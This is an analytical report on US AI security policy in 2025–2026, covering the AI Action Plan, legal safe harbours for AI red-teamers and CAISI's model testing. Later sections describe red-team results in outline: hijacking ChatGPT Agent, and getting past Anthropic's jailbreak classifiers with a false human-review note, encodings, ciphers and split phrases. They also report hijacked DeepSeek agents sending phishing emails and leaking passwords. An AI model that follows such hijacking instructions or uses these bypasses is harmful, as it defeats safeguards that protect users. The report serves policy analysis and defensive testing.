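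The clause governs how agencies deal with flaws, and it does not require companies to report any.

### Who tells whom

Under most of these provisions, information would go from the government to companies or between agencies. Companies could also send information to the government through the AI-ISAC, since members of sharing centres usually contribute warnings as well as receive them. But the plan does not require developers to report anything to the centre.

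A word search of the plan finds no mention of "safe harbor", "bounty" or "red team", and "disclose" appears only in an item that would require federally funded researchers to release certain datasets. None of the plan's security items provides outside researchers with a place to report vulnerabilities or protection from lawsuits, and none requires developers to test their models.

Researchers and companies could already report AI flaws to CISA voluntarily. The agency had issued a 33-page guide, the *JCDC AI Collaborative Playbook*, in the last week of the Biden administration, after exercises with government and industry specialists. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes a checklist covering what happened, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affected. People could email these details to CISA. The White House plan does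 not mention the guide, although it could have built on it.

### The requests and the final text

The table compares the consultation's main requests with the plan. "Partly adopted" means the plan addresses the same problem but leaves out an important part of the request.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal body to test frontier models for national security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Evaluations led by CAISI | Adopted |
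| Voluntary cooperation with that body | OpenAI, Google, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Evaluations "in partnership" with developers | Adopted |
| A duty on developers to test, at least in some circumstances | Anthropic, Hubbard and colleagues | No such duty | Absent |
| Tests that draw on classified knowledge, some of them run in classified facilities | Anthropic, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | National security agencies help with tests; wider use of classified computing, but not specifically for testing | Partly adopted |
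| Checks of foreign models for back doors | OpenAI | Evaluations led by CAISI | Adopted |
| Public investment in the science of testing | Frontier Model Forum | Guidelines, test beds and research | Adopted |
| Threat intelligence for AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure; help for developers against hackers and insiders | Partly adopted |
| Federal law to override state AI rules | OpenAI, Google | Less federal money for states with burdensome rules; a review by the communications regulator | Partly adopted |
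| Foreign acceptance of US test results | Google | No provision | Absent |
| A standard process for disclosing flaws in AI models | HackerOne | Agencies share flaws they know about | Absent |
| AI flaws in the CVE catalogue, or a separate process for them | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Use of existing sharing channels, with no mention of CVE | Partly adopted |
| Safe harbour for good-faith researchers | HackerOne, academics; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted guidance | No provision | Absent |
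| Red teaming of high-risk systems | HackerOne, Protect AI | No provision beyond the academic hackathon | Absent |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | No provision | Absent |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, one could mark the red-teaming request as partly adopted because of the hackathon, but HackerOne wanted repeated tests of high-risk systems, which are very different from an event for academics.

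The large developers got much, but not all, of what they wanted on government testing. The requests that would have protected outside researchers were the least successful. CSET thought that the plan reflected many of the recommendations from the more than 10,000 respondents, which is plausible, but it is much harder to show that a particular submission caused a particular line.

The vulnerability clause illustrates the difficulty. President Biden's Executive Order 14144, signed on 16 January 2025, had told the same three agencies to bring AI software vulnerabilities into their existing processes. The consultation opened three weeks later. In June, President Trump's order amended the Biden order and kept the instruction with a new deadline. Respondents who had asked for better handling of AI flaws could find a matching line in the plan, but the policy predated their requests.

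In June, before the plan appeared, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and kept it as a testing body. It is similarly hard to tell whether the submissions influenced that decision, because the institute's existing agreements with developers, private lobbying or officials' own views may also have contributed.

With so many responses, almost any plan would have matched many of them. Respondents had also read the administration's January order and its request for information, and some chose proposals and wording they expected officials to like. In those cases, a resemblance may show that the government influenced the submission. Draft texts or meeting records would be better evidence that a submission influenced the plan, as would an unusual idea that appeared in that submission first.

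If the plan borrowed an idea from Anthropic, it was most likely the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Four months earlier, Anthropic had proposed channels modelled on the existing sharing centres. But Anthropic wanted to connect frontier developers with intelligence agencies, whereas the White House wanted to spread warnings across critical infrastructure. The similarity is therefore at most weak evidence of borrowing.

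A request's absence from the plan is also weak evidence of what officials thought of it. OpenAI had acknowledged that overriding state law would take an act of Congress, and the White House limited its recommendations to those "this Administration can deliver". Officials may have agreed with OpenAI and still left the idea out.

### How specialists responded

Many business leaders welcomed the plan. In statements collected by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" and praised it for removing obstacles to AI. Security specialists commented more on particular items.

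The IT-ISAC, the existing sharing centre for the information technology industry, supported sharing more intelligence about AI threats, but pointed out that the government could already do so through trusted channels with the existing centres. This is a serious objection to the AI-ISAC. If agencies are withholding information because it is classified, or because nobody is responsible for releasing it, a new centre will have the same problem. A new centre makes more sense if the obstacle is that AI threats cut across sectors and no existing body sees all of them.

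The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, worried about the plan's support for openly shared models and called for an honest assessment of the national security risks of sharing increasingly powerful ones. The plan's approach to testing makes this concern more pressing because CAISI could find something dangerous after a model's release. A developer can then restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

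*AI in the Cyber Trenches*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, favoured adding AI to the incident response playbooks. It argued that planning for incidents was valuable because companies and governments lacked effective tools for the risks of current AI systems.

### What happened to the AI-ISAC

Six months after the plan came out, the AI-ISAC existed only as a draft memo. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports an update that Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave at an industry event on 3 February 2026. He said the "pre-decisional memo" contained several options and that he knew of no launch date. Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they didn't want to duplicate what private companies already had. According to Cybersecurity Dive,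 Andersen also hoped to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need for a parallel group later.

By then a private body already had the same name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), an October press release, announces a centre in Florida run from the offices of the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private association. This was not the centre that the White House had assigned to Homeland Security.

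By November 2026 there was no sign that the federal centre had opened, and the problem it was meant to address remained. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that multiple experts considered insufficient data sharing a key challenge in using AI for cyber defence. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued that the government and frontier AI companies also lacked shared facts and standard processes, so they had made up the rules as they went along in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. She proposed a new centre for information about AI threats.

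Staff shortages at CISA may explain some of the delay. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February that the agency was trying to rebuild its depleted workforce. In June the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. CISA still launched ANCHOR-CI, a framework for cooperation with critical infrastructure operators, as Edwards (2026) reported in July in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. That framework is not specific to AI.

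In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that designation would give the industry access to federal help, often free, such as incident response and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war.

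By November CISA seemed to be falling behind in that contest. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, found that CISA had no part in the public discussions about the AI task force President Trump had set up. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the task force might struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

### Guidance and playbooks

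Agencies made more visible progress on guidance, mostly through NIST. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the agency's later report. Participants said ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection or unauthorised actions by an AI agent. Disconnecting one computer may not stop a hijacked agent, because the agent can also act through other tools and services. Investigators may then struggle to reproduce what happened.

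These findings support the White House's view that incident procedures needed to change for AI. They also suggest that responders need records of what the agent did and a way to revoke its permissions, which a page on AI added to an old playbook would not provide. The supplier may hold some of those records, so participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and require suppliers to notify customers of incidents.

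NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to handling security incidents, to cover AI. Executive Gov reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have also been working on voluntary guidance for responding to AI incidents. This overlaps with the guidance the plan assigned to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, but it is unclear whether the agencies meant it to fulfill that assignment. It is also unclear whether CISA has revised its two federal playbooks.

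MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that by October 2026 the council of federal security chiefs had set up a working group on AI security governance and was preparing its second government-wide exercise in responding to incidents together.

The plan had omitted national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but the task force discussed them on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also considered ways for critical infrastructure companies to reveal vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gave those companies some protection when they shared threat information, but it was due to expire in December.

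## Legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems

Independent researchers who look for flaws in AI systems have less legal protection than infrastructure companies that share threat information, although security companies and academics asked for a safe harbour before, during and after the 2025 consultation. Anti-hacking law, copyright law and AI companies' terms of use all discourage these researchers. The government controls the two laws, but the companies' terms seem to discourage them most.

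### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that an AI developer could use the Act against a researcher who accesses its model in an unintended way, though they concede that the law on adversarial attacks is complicated. They also note that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss a copyright suit by the New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

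In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

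The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not affect civil claims, as a law firm points out in Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*, so a company can still sue a researcher whom prosecutors would not charge. The policy replaced one from 2014, and the department could replace it again without asking Congress.

For AI, the main difficulty is the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who checks whether a hiring model favours men is not looking for a security flaw, so the promise may not cover her. HackerOne has pressed this point for years. The gap is smaller than it first appears, because the policy also says that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. A researcher who uses her own account to get racist text out of a chatbot is therefore unlikely to be charged. She would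 have less protection if the company had banned her and she came back under another name, because the department still pursues people who have no authorisation at all.

### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including computer programs. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office (Federal Register, 2024). Security researchers already had an exemption when Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 for another that would cover research into bias in generative AI models.

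HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council wanted a broader exemption that would also cover research into other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also supported enabling it. Opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They thought the request had almost no limits and might even cover disc players with AI features.

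The Register recommended refusing the request. Her reasons are in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which examines how researchers actually get around the barriers they meet:

- **Accounts.** Hacking a login system could break section 1201. But the researchers described opening a new account after a ban or borrowing a colleague's, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
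- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register thought that they do not control access in the sense the statute requires. Researchers can also stay within them by spacing out their requests, which OpenAI's documentation explains how to do.
- **Guardrails.** These are the safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful output. The Register found the evidence thin on whether a person who gets past them gains access to any copyrighted work.

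She concluded that the companies' terms and control of their platforms were restricting the research, and that an exemption would not change either. The researchers had themselves supported this conclusion by citing Longpre and colleagues, who wrote that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), and the rule took effect on 28 October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer at the office, said the refusal to grant the exemption was not a judgement on the research. The Register had called the research important and thought it was probably fair use.

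Researchers did not get the exemption they asked for, but the Register of Copyrights' reasoning still helps them. If she is right, section 1201 does not apply to most of what they do. Her view rests on a limited record, though, and does not bind a court. An exemption would have removed the remaining doubt, which matters to a graduate student who cannot afford to settle the question in court.

### Security flaws and other flaws

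The Justice Department's policy and the existing copyright exemption both protect security research, but a single experiment can cover both security and other subjects. The Copyright Office looked at a study called *Do Anything Now*, which tested jailbreak prompts in thirteen areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, including malware, hate speech, fraud and financial advice. The office noticed that the techniques hardly varied from one area to another. A researcher could therefore have a good claim to protection when she asks for malware, but a weaker one when she uses the same technique to ask for hate speech.

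In early 2024, two industry organisations, the Hacking Policy Council and HackerOne, raised with NIST the AI harms that go beyond security. The Hacking Policy Council described testing as a safeguard against discrimination, bias and inaccuracy as well as poor security. HackerOne (2024) wanted companies to handle reports of non-security flaws through a separate process, because assessing a biased output and repairing a server often require different people. It cited a 2021 public contest in which hackers found unexpected unfairness in Twitter's algorithms. HackerOne also asked for existing liability protections to cover this work.

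There seems to be little reason for a researcher who finds a biased output to face more legal risk than one who finds a data leak, even though there are good practical reasons to send the two kinds of report to different teams.

### Account bans

A researcher usually needs an account to test a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company can close that account. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Many standard methods for finding flaws, such as jailbreaking, broke the terms of service of popular systems. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

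"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the one case it describes in detail, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, after he investigated whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Opening another account can also be difficult because companies may block the person's credit card and email address.

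The artist, Reid Southen, is also one of the paper's authors. The paper withholds details of most other suspensions to protect the people involved, and it bases much of its account of researchers' fears on its authors' informal conversations with colleagues. It acknowledges that this sample is imperfect and that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. The evidence shows that companies banned some well-intentioned researchers, but not how much research never happened as a result.

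Fear of a ban can also affect what researchers study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some may pick harmless attacks over dangerous ones, and many work on Meta's Llama models because they can download and test them without an account. As a result, researchers may learn least about the dangerous behaviour of models that require an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the companies' position as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

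### What the 2024 proposal would do

Some developers already had safe harbours, but these covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow the rules and still have no protection if the company disagreed.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would:

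- not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy;
- treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
- make no claim against them under section 1201;
- waive any terms of service that would prohibit the research;
- say publicly that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid harming users, and leave other people's data alone. The promises would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so it would no longer matter whether a flaw counts as a security flaw.

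The second promise, a technical safe harbour, covers account bans. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. It could let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and give them access through keys traceable to the institution, which would be responsible for misuse. A company unwilling to let others help decide who gets access could run an open appeals process instead. Advance approval is faster for someone at a university, but an amateur without an institution would probably depend on appeals.

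A company can promise not to sue researchers, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. This matters most in tests of image generators, because producing some kinds of image is illegal whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance for such tests and thought that guaranteed protection might require a new law.

Before the paper was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. According to the paper, the safe harbour's scope was still ambiguous.

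In 2025 a larger group that included HackerOne staff published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to HackerOne's summary, the paper proposes a standard report for AI flaws, clear rules for testers with a safe harbour, and a central hub to collect and analyse reports. The hub would help with flaws that several companies' models share, but a safe harbour from one company does not protect a researcher who tests the same attack on a rival's model.

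### Objections to a safe harbour

Critics worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could judge afterwards. Someone who stole data or ignored the disclosure rules would have no defence. This is a good answer for lawsuits, since a judge can take months to examine the facts, but it is less convincing for account bans. A company that sees a user asking for help with a nerve agent has to decide quickly whether to cut off access, and the harm may be done before anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from criminals is the main challenge. Advance approval by a university would help, but it would exclude some capable people.

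Publishing a method can also help attackers. The usual response is the 90-day period of confidentiality. The Copyright Office found that researchers also already limit what they publish by leaving out harmful outputs, shortening them or showing only a few examples. But a time limit works best when the company can fix the flaw before it ends. A weakness like prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so the attack may still work after the 90 days. In such cases, a safe harbour could require researchers to withhold the working prompt and describe only the type of attack. Users would still learn about the risk, but other scientists would find the result harder to check.

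A more recent complaint is the number of bad reports, many written with AI. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the little-known security site pwnkit, says that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, decided to close its bug bounty because of them. Some of these reports described functions that did not exist. The audit also says that HackerOne now penalises people who submit invented flaws or send reports in bulk, and permanently bans them for a third offence.

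This is a real problem, but curl experienced it with a programme that paid for reports. A safe harbour protects people from lawsuits and bans, but does not oblige a company to pay them or read everything they send. More precise instructions may also reduce the number of weak reports. HackerOne told NIST in 2024 that when testers have a vague goal, such as producing a certain kind of image, they submit results that match the goal's wording but not its purpose.

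### HackerOne's voluntary version

The Action Plan included no safe harbour, so HackerOne asked the government again. In October 2025, when the White House science office was asking which regulations held back AI, HackerOne (2025) answered that researchers were working in a legal grey area. It asked the office to lead a cross-agency effort to write clear protections for good-faith AI research. HackerOne had already asked the Justice Department in April 2024 to amend its charging policy, and it reported that nobody had yet extended protection to this wider research.

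Three months later, on 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a private substitute, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the help page for its customers, says the promise extends to attempts to get past safety measures or produce unintended outputs. It also says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, which answers the complaint about Meta's and Anthropic's older policies.

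HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a shop runs a chatbot on another company's model, the shop can permit tests of its chatbot but may be unable to give permission on behalf of the model's developer. The announced commitments include no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open, although the exemptions from terms of service might help with that. Customers must also choose the AI safe harbour themselves, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one, for ordinary security research, by default for new programmes.

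HackerOne's announcement did not name any organisation that had adopted the AI version. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but a customer may use the platform without accepting these terms. Adopters can display a badge on their HackerOne pages, so researchers can check for adoption one company at a time. By November 2026 there was no public sign that any frontier developer had adopted the terms.

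### The developers' own rules

Frontier developers have mostly kept control of outside testing. OpenAI selects members of its red-team network through an application process and assigns their work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. This can bring in rare expertise, but it is a poor substitute for research the company did not request, because the company chooses both the testers and the subject.

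OpenAI encourages good-faith research, and anyone can report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws to it without joining the network. Its newer Safety Bug Bounty accepts some reports that go beyond ordinary security, but it excludes general jailbreaks.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, covers people who test its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. They may do only what is needed to prove that the flaw exists. They may not tell anyone else about it without notice from the company, although Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. These terms are ordinary for a data leak, but they fit less well with research on how often a model gives dangerous advice, because measuring a rate may take thousands of attempts, far more than proving that the problem exists.

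Older technology companies use similar wording. IBM's safe harbour (2025) defines good-faith research in terms that closely follow the Justice Department's, including the reference to a "security flaw or vulnerability". Safe harbours that copy the department's definition have the same gap. If the department broadened its definition, some companies might do the same, although they would not have to.

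### US law in late 2026

The main US rules appear to have stayed the same. When CyberScoop wrote about HackerOne's safe harbour in January 2026, the Justice Department had issued no further guidance on AI research. In the spring, the Hacking Policy Council's *What We Do* still said that outdated laws restrict AI red teaming and expose it to liability. In November the council was urging the new AI task force to protect legitimate security research in its recommendations.

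Supporters can seek a new copyright exemption. Exemptions last three years, and the next set is due in October 2027. The Register invited AI researchers to apply again if they can show that section 1201 is obstructing them, which will be difficult if she was right that it mostly isn't.

A commentary in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that Congress should write into law both the Justice Department's policy and the copyright exemption for security research. Researchers would no longer depend on a policy that the department can withdraw. But if Congress kept the current definition of security research, people who test for bias or dangerous advice would still have no clear protection, and AI companies could still close their accounts.

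## The US government's testing centre, 2025 to 2026

The Action Plan assigned the testing of frontier models to a body that was already doing it. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Executive Order 14110, and placed it in NIST. NIST is a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and guidelines, which companies mostly follow by choice.

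In August 2024 the institute reached its first agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announces that Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and that it would study their capabilities and risks and suggest safety improvements. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published in December 2024, summarises the results of tests that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart.

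The institute survived the repeal of Biden's order. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role appeared largely unchanged. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and looking for back doors in adversaries' models.

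CAISI has never had the power to make a company hand over a model. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to it. A developer can release a model even after CAISI has found a problem. Congress has never written CAISI's responsibilities into law, so an administration can easily change them, as Lutnick changed its name.

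### The agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes access to models before release, further assessment after it, and joint research. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions.

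Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do without mistaking a refusal for inability, and see what an attacker might get from the model if its safeguards failed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which Anthropic and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had requested in the consultation.

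CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not break the total down by company or disclose how often a result had led a developer to change or delay a model.

The announcement was online for less than a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page had disappeared by 11 May, and that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. A month later, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on frontier models. There is no sign that the agreements ended.

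### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work with OpenAI in July 2025 is the clearest public example of a company fixing a flaw that CAISI found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for a user, including on websites where the user has logged in.

CAISI used its access to the product before release to learn how the system worked. It then red-teamed the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities, both conventional software flaws. The team at first thought other protections in the product would stop an attacker from exploiting them, but later found that it could get around those protections by also hijacking the agent.

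The combined attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI published its account on 12 September, about two months after the tests, leaving out the technical details. Publishing after the fix is the usual order in coordinated disclosure. The fix was much faster than Microsoft's repair of Copilot, which took five months, and a direct line between the testers and OpenAI's engineers probably helped. In its account, OpenAI does not explain whether it repaired the two software flaws, made hijacking harder, or both. If it only repaired the software, someone could still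 try to hijack the agent and combine that with a different flaw.

The case is a good argument for employing testers who understand both software and AI models, since a specialist in only one might have thought the other half of the attack was harmless. It is weaker evidence for pre-deployment evaluation, because CAISI found the flaws when customers were already using the product, although early access had helped it prepare.

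### Anthropic's safeguards

CAISI and the UK institute also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the teams examined several versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out. Anthropic gave them unprotected models, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt, which ordinary users don't see. Testers could tell from a falling score that an attack was getting closer to working, even if the system still blocked it.

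The testers could get past early classifiers simply by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, a weakness Anthropic patched. They also developed a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation in a form the classifiers missed. Anthropic decided that patching this one attack would not be enough, so it restructured the safeguards. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful phrase into innocent-looking pieces.

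Anthropic gave no repair times and did not separate CAISI's findings from those of the British team. Its experience still suggests that a single deadline for fixing AI flaws would be hard to set, because fixes may range from a small correction to a redesign.

NIST presented the work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a result of the Action Plan, but both collaborations had been running for about a year when the plan appeared. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) opens with the president's instructions in the plan and links to the companies' posts for details. Nearly everything readers know about the work comes from the companies, which have good reason to choose examples that end with a successful fix.

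### An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI has published more about Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares it with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test.

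| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
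| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

CAISI calculated the overall rating with a method that psychologists use to mark exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, with equal weight for each field. It then scaled ability so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

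CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results close to those of models about two months old. The model was cheap for its ability, though, costing less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

The eight-month figure depends heavily on the first three tests in the table. On each of the other six, DeepSeek came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so outsiders can't fully repeat the comparison, but developers also can't easily train models on the questions. CAISI committed to its set of tests beforehand, which is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that it picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. The hacking result is less certain because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from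 only some of the challenges.

These tests measure ability, and the table doesn't show whether outsiders could hijack the model. CAISI had tested for hijacking in an earlier evaluation of three DeepSeek models, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

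The Action Plan also asked for back-door checks, but NIST's summary includes no results from them. Lutnick declared in the release that "American AI dominates". His department promotes American technology, so it helps that CAISI published its methods along with its conclusions.

### When the public reports stopped

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The main source is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished on 10 June as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to the article, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction, which was to last for as long as it took to implement an executive order that President Trump had signed the week before. Hsiao (2026) covered the same news the same day in *Trump administration reportedly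 halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

Some later accounts, including HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, say new assessments stopped in August. HeadTopics appears to have misread an Associated Press story published on 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which says Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then, they had been missing for about two months.

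The instruction therefore dates from early June, by the 10th at the latest. The last evaluation known to have come out before it, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, was released on 1 May and was still the newest item on NIST's list of CAISI updates on 4 June. But in July, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentioned a published assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That assessment was not on the June list. CAISI may have published it in the few days before the instruction, or officials may have allowed an exception.

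During the halt on publication, CAISI continued to test models and advise other agencies. It had never published most of its work, and the June list included only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations. But the published evaluations let outsiders check its methods and gave businesses independent evidence about models they might use. The executive order introduced a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and security agencies are less likely than a civilian body to share their findings.

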